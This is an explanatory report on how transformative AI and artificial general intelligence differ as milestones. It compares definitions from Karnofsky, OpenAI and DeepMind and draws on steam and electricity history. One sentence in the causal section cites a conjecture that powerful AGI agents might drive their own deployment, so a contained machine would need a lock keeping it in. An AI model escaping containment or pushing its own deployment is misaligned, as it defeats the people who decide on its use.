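# Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence as independent milestones

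## What do "transformative AI" and "artificial general intelligence" mean?

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. The first term describes AI's effect on the world and the second describes its abilities, so a set of quite limited systems could perhaps transform the world before AGI exists, and AGI could perhaps arrive and change rather little. Many people still treat the two as one event, because a machine that could do nearly all human thinking seems likely to remake the economy.

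AGI is the older term. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could stand in for human intelligence in industry or war. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Shane Legg independently coined the phrase in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. "Transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky set out its usual meaning for Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, was then about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority.

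### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky wanted to judge how important AI was as a cause, by which he meant how many people it would affect and how deeply. For US policy, he and his colleagues had looked for changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he started with a larger question, asking which developments in history were the most significant and whether AI could compare. He thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. His short definition of transformative AI therefore covers any AI that "precipitates" a change as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more so.

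Transformative AI is a higher bar than it sounds. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, both world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions.

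Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort the looser uses of "transformative" into three levels. AI is "narrowly transformative" if it could change one domain in a practically irreversible way, as nuclear weapons changed war. It is "transformative" if the change would affect most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and "radically transformative" if it would also bring radical changes in the basic measures of human progress and well-being. Only radically transformative AI matches Karnofsky's definition, so an AI boom as big as electrification would not meet it.

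Since "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI meets it by fitting any one of three descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing some other technology, where that technology later gets the main credit for a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
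- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre that does more than anything else to drive such a transition.

Under the description about scientists, an AI could qualify by developing another technology that changes the world, such as an extremely cheap and clean source of energy. It must be able to do this without help, but Karnofsky thought human scientists might well work alongside such systems and make faster progress that way. The description about jobs includes a limit on cost, so a system that did a translator's work for fifty times a translator's pay would not qualify. It also refers to the jobs of 2016, so the standard stays the same as the labour market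 changes.

An AI could be transformative on either definition without consciousness, emotions, or many of the abilities that people have. This property is mechanism neutrality, which means that the definition depends on an AI's effect, whatever kind of system causes it. Karnofsky wanted to include, for example, AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Another example was AI that speeds up a few very important areas of science while remaining limited in others. A third was AI that greatly cuts the labour needed to interpret surveillance data, although he left open whether that would be a big enough change to count.

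Karnofsky had two reasons for defining transformative AI so broadly. First, different systems may bring different benefits and risks. AI that lets a government watch everybody poses a different problem from a machine that outthinks everybody, and a funder who looked only for humanlike machines could miss the surveillance problem. Second, he thought there were many possible paths to transformative AI, not all of which require copying most of what a human brain does. This mattered to his view that the chance of seeing it within 20 years was at least 10%.

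Because the definition of transformative AI is neutral, it gives an engineer almost no guidance on what to look for. Definitions of AGI are supposed to give more.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition was still in the charter in June 2026. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but doesn't define AGI.

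OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) credit this definition with offering a possible way to measure AGI that doesn't depend on how the machine does the work. They also see two problems. Some of what people call intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. And a system only produces economic value once somebody uses it, so a machine that could do the work might not count as AGI if law or ethics kept it out of use. Taken literally, the definition also covers physical work such as bricklaying, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant it to, because the company shut down its robotics research division in 2021. In the charter, OpenAI also predicts that AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI", so even a company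 whose mission is AGI expects AI to matter before AGI arrives.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, have a framework of their own, and one of its six principles is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". If a system demonstrably can do the required tasks at the required standard, it is AGI, whether or not anyone releases it. The framework itself is a grid. Along one side is generality, which is either narrow or general. Along the other is performance:

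- "Emerging": equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- "Competent": at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- "Expert": at least the 90th percentile.
- "Exceptional": at least the 99th percentile. Earlier versions called this level "Virtuoso"; the new name appears in the version of September 2025.
- "Superhuman": better than everyone.

On the grid, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman and narrow, while ChatGPT, as of September 2023, was emerging and general. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best fits many earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's charter sets a standard closer to "Exceptional AGI". A system could therefore meet one company's definition of AGI well before it met another's.

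Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks for their grid or say what share of them a system must pass, except that it will probably be very high but a little short of 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, adds that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. Burnell and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, have since proposed a way to fill in the tasks. They name ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The grid instead compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, so its written English, for example, is compared only with that of people fluent in English. On tasks that take training, the median adult sets a much lower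 bar than the median trained adult.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system with at least the mental range of a well-educated adult and at least the same level of skill across that range. It scores systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and a score of 100% is AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on about a century of cognitive testing. Many of the test items look easy, such as saying whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme or drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

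GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. The scores are also out of date, as their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

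Hendrycks and colleagues say they are writing about human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". Their AGI score leaves out the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they don't offer it as a direct predictor of automation. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for AI that makes human labour economically obsolete, which, unlike their AGI, includes physical tasks.

### Generality, performance, autonomy and being one system

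Much confusion about AGI comes from treating four properties as one. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. A handyman who can fix a tap and hang a door has more of it than a piano tuner. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality into five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, they objected to Morris and colleagues presenting it as a choice between narrow and general.

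Performance is how well a system does a given task. A chess app on a phone can beat almost anyone, but it can't do anything else.

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing it. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts by itself while its owner is at work has a fair amount of autonomy but few abilities. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an agent. They argue that greater ability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it, so people might build an AGI and choose never to let it act alone.

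Another question is whether a single system has all the abilities. A hospital can treat nearly any illness, though no single doctor in it can. This may be the hardest of the four to check, because modern AI products combine a model with tools and sometimes with other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a bit like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard heavy use of outside search as a workaround that hides a weak memory.

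| Definition | Generality | Performance | Autonomy | One system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Required | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues | Wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Graded in levels | On a separate scale | Not stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten broad cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Not scored separately | "An AI", with outside aids suspect |
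| Karnofsky's short definition | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Capability milestones and impact milestones

A capability milestone is a threshold that depends on what a system can do, such as Orville Wright's flight in 1903. An impact milestone depends on what has happened in the world. Aviation reached one about half a century later, when more passengers crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea. That change also required airports, better engines and affordable tickets. A handful of witnesses could confirm Wright's flight the same day, but confirming the change in Atlantic travel required passenger statistics that came later.

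The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* defines AGI by its capabilities and transformative AI by its impact. This distinction is roughly right, but people don't always use the terms this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published an overview of definitions called *AGI*, which includes some that set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP, both of which are measures of impact. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered the profit figure, but Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent.

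Karnofsky's detailed definition also mixes capability and impact. Systems would pass the test about jobs and wages once they could do the work at a price comparable to human labor, even if no employer had adopted them. The test about surveillance and weapons concerns only impact. The test about scientists requires both, because the AI must be able to do the research and the resulting technology must change the world. This fits Karnofsky's statement that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one.

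Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think "transformative AI" is more helpful for discussing large effects on society than terms like "AGI" and "human-level AI". They argue that those terms are poorly defined and focus most of the concern on humanlike or very general machines, when AI could have very large effects without human-level cognitive abilities. They accept that the breadth of "transformative AI" is also a weakness, so they propose levels of transformative AI.

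Their levels, however, refer to AI with the *potential* to cause a change, because nobody can be certain beforehand whether a system will cause one. Similarly, Muehlhauser writes that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that AI would make the impact more or less inevitable within its forecast period, but didn't necessarily expect the impact itself by then. On that reading, transformative AI could arrive years before its impact appears in the statistics, which makes it much closer to a capability milestone than the short definition suggests.

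## Does either milestone imply the other?

On the usual definitions, neither milestone implies the other. They are logically independent, meaning that whether one has been reached does not settle whether the other has. Other definitions could give a different answer, and even on the usual ones, AGI might make a transformation much more likely.

### The four combinations

Take some future date. By then, either AGI exists or it doesn't, and either AI has brought about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution or it hasn't. That gives four combinations, and it is easy to invent a scenario for each:

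- Both: a company rents out an AI that can do nearly any desk job for less than a clerk's wage. Businesses and laboratories take it up, and a generation later daily life differs from today's as much as today's differs from life in 1750.
- Neither: AI turns into a very good set of office tools, as spreadsheets did. Accountants get more done, no tool can do a job outside its own field, and the economy grows at its usual rate.
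- Transformation only: one specialised system designs new materials, another controls fusion reactors, and energy becomes almost free. Farming, industry and cities change beyond recognition, though none of the systems could plan a birthday party.
- AGI only: a government laboratory builds a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. Its ministers take fright and keep it in a guarded building with no network connection. Twenty years later, life outside is much the same.

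Each of these four stories is coherent, so each rules out a logical connection between the milestones. The guarded building shows that AGI doesn't guarantee transformation, and the fusion story shows that transformation doesn't require AGI. The "both" story shows that AGI doesn't rule transformation out, and the "neither" story shows that the world need not reach either milestone. But a coherent story can still be very unlikely, so the four scenarios don't show how likely each outcome is.

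Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, lists its own four transformations without advanced AGI. In the first, narrow AI revolutionises energy and ends poverty. In the others, AI automates a large share of current tasks, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and entrench itself, and somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills nearly everyone. These scenarios don't necessarily lack AGI, because the list excludes only the top two levels of Google DeepMind's scale, where AI beats at least 99% of skilled people. An AI at the "Competent" level, which matches the median skilled adult, could be at work in any of the four, and many people would call that AGI. The energy scenario is the clearest case of transformation without AGI, because its AI is described as narrow.

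The combination can also change over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, separates three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products, and later it has measurable effects on things like productivity, jobs or national security. In the report's example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, in which case the world would spend at least fifteen years with AGI and no transformation. "AGI only" would then be a phase, so the scenario of the guarded building would still hold if the doors opened eventually.

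### Karnofsky's weaker claim

Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be "for the most part" a less restrictive term than AGI, which he took to mean a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. An AI could therefore be transformative without being AGI. He thought AGI would "likely (though not definitely)" pass his test about jobs and wages, and so meet his short definition of transformative AI too. He also thought that an AI this broad would probably far surpass people in some fields, which would give it further ways to qualify.

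In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's copy of the post, Karnofsky says AGI might not be transformative if it costs too much to compete with human workers. He considered this a fairly minor gap between the two milestones, because computing has tended to get cheaper quickly.

The gap is probably bigger than that. Picking fruit and laying bricks aren't intellectual tasks under his definition of AGI, so a machine could meet it without being able to do either. But the jobs test covers the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, and a great many of those tasks are manual. An AGI without good robots might fail on the number of jobs, however cheap it was. It might still pass on the alternative measure, half of the world's wages, since desk work tends to pay better. Whether it would pass depends on wage data as well as the definitions.

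### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Similarly, two people could agree on every fact about the machine in the guarded building and still disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

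A machine kept behind a locked door isn't transformative on Karnofsky's short definition, because it hasn't precipitated anything. It may be transformative on his detailed definition, because the clause about jobs depends only on what a system can do. The machine meets that clause if it can do enough of the jobs and is cheap enough to run.

Definitions of transformative AI differ subtly in whether they require actual effects or only potential ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected four definitions. Karnofsky's uses the verb "precipitates", but Dafoe's, from 2018, covers advanced AI that "could lead to" radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and Zhang and Dafoe's covers systems whose long-term impacts "may be" as profound as the industrial revolution. Almost any AGI *could* lead to radical change, so AGI implies transformative AI nearly by default under Dafoe's wording. Horowitz's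 definition doesn't mention effects. It covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, so every AGI below superintelligence qualifies, even if it has no effects.

Epoch AI, a research group quoted by Convergence Analysis, more carefully defines transformative AI as AI that "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution". Under this definition, AGI implies transformative AI only if wide deployment would have that effect. A reading between actual and potential impact would require the impact to be essentially guaranteed, even if most of it had yet to happen. Muehlhauser compares the impact of AI to that of the industrial revolution, which may have reached that point by 1810. On this reading, the machine in the guarded building would be transformative only if its release, or something else with the same result, was almost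 certain to happen.

Definitions of AGI have the same ambiguity. METR uses the term for AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". "Automates" could mean that the AI has taken over the work or that it is able to. METR also lists a definition from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who defines AGI as 10% economic growth. At that annual rate, an economy doubles in a little over seven years, so if the growth lasted, AGI in Nadella's sense would bring a transformation.

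Whether transformative AI implies AGI depends partly on whether a group of systems can count as AGI. OpenAI's charter and Karnofsky's clause about jobs both refer to "systems" in the plural, and the charter's threshold, most economically valuable work, is nearly the same as Karnofsky's, more than half of the world's wages. The definitions differ on autonomy, quality and cost, but AI that met one would come close to meeting the other. If AGI must be a single system, transformative AI doesn't imply AGI, because a thousand specialised programs might do the work between them. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) gives this requirement some support, arguing that an ensemble of narrow capabilities "is not obviously the same thing as general intelligence". It also criticises definitions of AGI based on breadth of tasks for counting outputs and ignoring costs, which means that a system could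 qualify as AGI even if it were prohibitively expensive.

| Choice | Wording that keeps the milestones apart | Wording that ties them together |
|---|---|---|
| Actual or potential effect | AI is transformative only once the change happens, so an unused AGI doesn't qualify | AI is transformative if it could cause the change, so nearly any AGI qualifies |
| Cost | The AI must do the work at about human cost, so an expensive AGI can fail | Ability is enough at any price |
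| One system or many | AGI must be a single system, so a collection can transform the world without it | A collection can be AGI, so automating most work comes close to implying AGI |
| Physical work | The test for transformation includes manual jobs and the test for AGI doesn't | Both tests include manual jobs, or neither does |
| Measure of AGI | Performance on tasks | Economic growth, which already includes the effect |

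A choice from the right-hand column usually removes only one obstacle. For example, an AGI that meets the cost requirement can still fail at manual work. AGI strictly implies transformative AI only if a definition removes every obstacle, and Karnofsky's definition deliberately doesn't.

### Logical, statistical and causal independence

Two things can be logically independent but statistically dependent. Smoke and fire, for example, nearly always occur together, though neither logically implies the other. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of existing by a certain date. She puts the chance that AI will have transformed the world by then at 70% if AGI exists and 15% if it doesn't.

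| Invented example | Transformation | No transformation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.60 |
| No AGI | 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06 | 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

She gives every combination some chance, as she should if none of them is contradictory. But the two milestones are far from statistically independent. If they were independent, the chance of getting both would be 0.60 × 0.48, or 0.288, but she puts it at 0.42. If she learned that AI had transformed the world, her probability that AGI existed would rise from 60% to 87.5% (0.42 divided by 0.48). She can accept everything in the four scenarios and still think it 76% likely that the world will get both milestones or neither.

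She could make the two milestones statistically independent by changing her estimates, without changing what either term means. If she thought transformation also had a 70% chance without AGI, its total probability would be 0.70, and the probability of both would be 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, as independence requires.

A different definition of transformative AI can also change her probabilities, even if she expects the same future. Suppose 0.12 of the 0.18 she gives to AGI without transformation is for cases where AGI goes unused but would transform the world if widely deployed. Under Epoch's wording, those cases count as transformative AI. With the rest of the table unchanged, her probability of both milestones rises to 0.54, and her total for transformative AI rises from 0.48 to 0.60. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore report probabilities of transformative AI that are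 twelve percentage points apart.

The table doesn't show why the milestones go together, so whether they are causally independent is a separate question. AGI might cause the transformation by doing research or taking over most office work. The transformation might also lead to AGI, if narrow AI made the world rich enough to fund the necessary research. Or both might result from something else, such as cheap computing and heavy investment.

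The effect of an intervention depends on which of these explanations is correct. Suppose everyone obeys a treaty that bans AGI but allows narrow AI. If AGI itself accounts for the whole difference between 15% and 70%, the treaty cuts the chance of transformation from 48% to 15%. If cheap computing and investment account for all of it, the chance stays at 48%. The forecaster's table is the same in both cases. A table that showed no correlation wouldn't prove causal independence either, because AGI might speed up science and also scare governments into restricting every kind of AI, and the two effects might cancel out.

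Some researchers argue that AGI would cause the transformation. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" may precipitate rapid social change. Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment. Convergence Analysis goes further and argues that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about powerful AGI agents, because the pace of change would depend on the agents' goals and abilities. If so, the guarded building in the story would need a lock that keeps the machine in as well as people out. These are all conjectures about systems the writers hadn't seen, and none provides a number to replace the invented 70%.

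### Is AGI a fact about a system or about the world?

So far, this report has treated AGI as a milestone about a system and transformative AI as one about the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, think that OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, also describes the state of the world. In their view, whether AI meets that definition depends on products, institutions and permissions at least as much as on the AI itself, so they consider it a category error to test for it in a laboratory.

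Their example is a medical researcher, whose job includes running experiments on people. Society shouldn't and won't let an AI do this on a large scale by itself, so an AI can't do the researcher's job, however capable it is. They add that nobody can simulate real workplaces well enough to find out in advance what an AI could do in them. People would know only after AI had spread through the economy, which makes definitions based on impact useless for anticipating anything.

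If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the two milestones are harder to separate than the four scenarios suggest. An AI that was actually outperforming people at most valuable work across the economy would already have brought about much of the transformation, and they accept that it would unquestionably have a large impact. AGI without transformation would then be nearly impossible. This is an odd result, because they are among the people who most doubt that building AGI would change the world quickly.

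The best reply is to read "outperform" as an ability under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. Morris and colleagues take this approach when they define AGI by its potential, without requiring deployment. A ban on AI experiments limits what an AI may do but doesn't reduce its abilities, just as a surgeon who loses her licence is no less skilled the next day. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar line elsewhere in their argument between an AI's capability, which belongs to the system, and its power, which depends on the environment people put it in.

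This reply works only if somebody states the conditions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence" because people differ enormously, and there is no agreed set of tasks and no fixed budget of time or money for comparing a machine with a person. It concludes that "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" and can't be the basis of a theoretical definition. That seems right about the bare phrase, but a comparison with a population can still be definite. "Faster than 90% of British adults over 100 metres" is relative to a population, and it can be tested with a stopwatch. A usable definition of AGI would have to name the tasks, the people, the tools, the budget and the permissions. It would also need a date, as Karnofsky's clause about jobs has, because work gets cheaper when machines take it over, which changes the list of the most valuable work.

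Their point about evidence is harder to answer. An AI could be able to run a hospital ward for a year, and no short test would prove it. Morris and colleagues want tests built from real tasks that people value, even if such tests are harder to automate and score. Sarma and colleagues concede that the broad abilities people worry about most may be difficult to verify in a laboratory. But employers could try a system in a few hundred real jobs, chosen at random, and learn a good deal about how it would do in the rest. Such a trial would require some deployment, but far too little to transform the economy or society.

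Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that nobody can confirm an impact before it happens. But people prepare for recessions and pandemics, which they can't confirm in advance either. Even if the industrial revolution's effects were all but guaranteed by 1810, someone alive then could hardly have proved it, but they could have estimated how likely those effects were, as Karnofsky did for transformative AI.

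## What does the industrial revolution show about transformation without general machines?

Karnofsky measures transformative AI against the agricultural or industrial revolution, and neither involved a machine that could do more than a few kinds of work. A spinning mule, for example, could only spin yarn. The industrial revolution is good evidence that specialised tools can help to transform the world, but people worked alongside those tools at every stage, so it is less clear what this implies about narrow AI.

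### General-purpose technologies

Economists often explain long waves of growth by general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, much room for improvement and large effects on other industries. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described most of them as "enabling technologies", which open up opportunities instead of offering finished solutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt a 2005 definition by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, which adds a sequence in which the technology starts with much room for improvement and only "eventually" comes to be widely used, to have many uses and to produce many spillovers, meaning benefits to people other than its makers and buyers.

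Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's main idea was "innovational complementarity", which means that when the core technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. The small, cheap electric motor, for instance, made it worth designing tools that no steam engine could have driven. Each new use also enlarges the market for the core technology, which gives its makers more reason to improve it. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) traces high-pressure steam engines to the tin mines of early nineteenth-century Cornwall, where an engine that burned less coal was valuable because coal was very expensive. Textile mills couldn't use such engines economically until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Makers and users can both be slow to start, because each side's gains depend on what the other does.

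"General-purpose" here refers to the range of uses people find for a technology. An electric motor has thousands of uses but no intelligence, so AI could become a general-purpose technology without anyone building AGI.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam power in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, when steam reached the same level as water power. Even in 1870, almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton, and farming had hardly any.

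Crafts estimated steam's effect by growth accounting, a method for dividing an economy's growth among its sources. The basic formula is:

contribution to growth = share of the economy × growth rate

For steam engines, the share is the part of national income earned by the engines as capital, and the growth rate is that of steam horsepower per worker. From 1760 to 1800, horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but steam's share of income was only 0.1%, so steam contributed 0.001 × 4.3, or about 0.004 percentage points a year. From 1870 to 1910, horsepower per worker grew slightly more slowly, at 3.9% a year, but steam contributed twenty times as much because its share had risen to 2.2%.

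Engines also became cheaper to run, and Crafts counted this separately. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost about £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use by the end of the period, the saving came to £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. That adds about 0.05 percentage points a year over forty years. Crafts added similar estimates for railways, which ran on steam, to the total. The table gives his results in percentage points of annual growth in British labour productivity.

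| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total from steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to productivity growth during the classic decades of the industrial revolution. Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year from 1780 to 1831 and by about 1.15% a year from 1831 to 1873. On these figures, steam accounted for roughly 4% of the growth in the earlier period, or about a fiftieth of a percentage point a year, and a quarter in the later one. If the revolution's impact was all but guaranteed by 1810, as Muehlhauser suggests, that happened while steam was still adding very little to growth.

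An earlier version of Crafts's study put the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention and concludes that steam realised its potential only with high-pressure engines after 1850. Early engines used so much fuel that water power remained cheaper for many purposes. Those built before Watt's burned about fifteen times as much coal for the same power as engines of the early twentieth century.

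Growth accounting can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, and Crafts's totals leave out spillovers, such as the gains from factories clustering together once better engines made this easier. He thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. They may have been much more important afterwards. Including them would increase steam's total effect, but that effect would still come late. Crafts thinks it is a mistake to explain nineteenth-century British growth mainly by steam.

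### Electricity

Electricity spread faster, though it also took decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David (1990) dated its start to Edison's lamp of 1879 and his generating stations of 1881. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes what factory owners did in the meantime. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts hanging from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

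The first factory owners to install electric motors usually replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s, some factories moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for one group of machines. Under "unit drive", which spread later, every machine had its own motor, so factories could remove the shafts.

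Cheaper power was only a small part of the benefit of electric drive. Energy was usually 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% saving on fuel would have cut total costs by less than 1%. Owners gained more from the new layout. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, move them without stopping production elsewhere, and run cranes overhead. In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, but they show that engineers understood the main advantage of electricity about two decades before the productivity boom.

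David attributed the delay partly to owners already having factories that worked. Scrapping a serviceable building full of shafts didn't pay, so the best designs had to wait for new plants. New plants also required expertise, which took time to develop. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David as saying that people had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, which gradually built up "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers".

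US manufacturing productivity boomed in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

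Changes in the labor market were another common cause. Mass immigration from Europe had brought in more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, and then war and new laws ended it. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and fewer workers left. David and Wright attribute the boom to these changes combined with electrification. Electricity's effect on individual factories is also hard to check because the original records of the US manufacturing census no longer exist, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains.

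According to Crafts, electricity gave its main boost to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, half the lag for steam. Both technologies required people to reorganise their work. The IMF (2025) says steam meant moving workers into factories, electricity meant new production lines, and computing meant changing how firms run their administration.

### The productivity J-curve

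Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on investments such as training, new procedures and redesigned products. Official statistics miss much of this investment, so measured productivity falls during it. Later, when the investment starts to pay off, measured productivity rises faster than true productivity, because the statistics count the extra output but not all the assets that helped produce it.

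Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a month. The owner takes ten of them off the line for a year to redesign it, and output falls to 900 chairs a month. All 100 are still on the payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are producing a valuable design. When the new line opens, the 100 workers make 1,300 chairs a month. Measured productivity is now 44% above its low point, and the year of design work never appears in the figures as an investment.

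*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models growth driven by general-purpose technologies and produces a similar pattern. In the model, each new technology affects the economy only after people have developed enough compatible inputs. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall while people develop these inputs, and grow faster afterward.

A dip doesn't guarantee a later surge, though, because productivity figures can also be disappointing when a technology never amounts to much. Jovanovic and Rousseau identify growth slowdowns in both the electrical and computer eras. In 2002, they argued that growth would be higher in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Robert Gordon was more pessimistic, arguing that information technology was less important than electricity. The half-century is only half over, but growth in most rich countries so far fits Gordon's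 view better. Weak productivity figures for AI would likewise leave it unclear whether a surge was coming.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons changed the world without any such delay. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and used two more against Japanese cities the following month. A single government paid for the weapons and decided how to use them, so their effect didn't depend on thousands of firms finding them profitable.

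Nuclear weapons are the model for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "narrowly transformative" AI. Nuclear technology has affected only a few areas of life, so it isn't a general-purpose technology like electricity, which has affected almost all of them. But the change nuclear weapons made would outlast them, because governments that dismantled every warhead would still know how to build more.

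Nuclear weapons, however, have not caused a transition on Karnofsky's scale. They changed what governments dared to do, but they did not affect health, wealth and energy use nearly as much as the industrial revolution did. An all-out nuclear war could have been a large enough change, and a catastrophic one. That possibility gives some support to Karnofsky's clause about surveillance and autonomous weapons, under which AI could transform the world through one important domain. But since the war never happened, nuclear weapons are only an example of a narrow technology that could have caused such a transition.

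### Did any single technology match the whole revolution?

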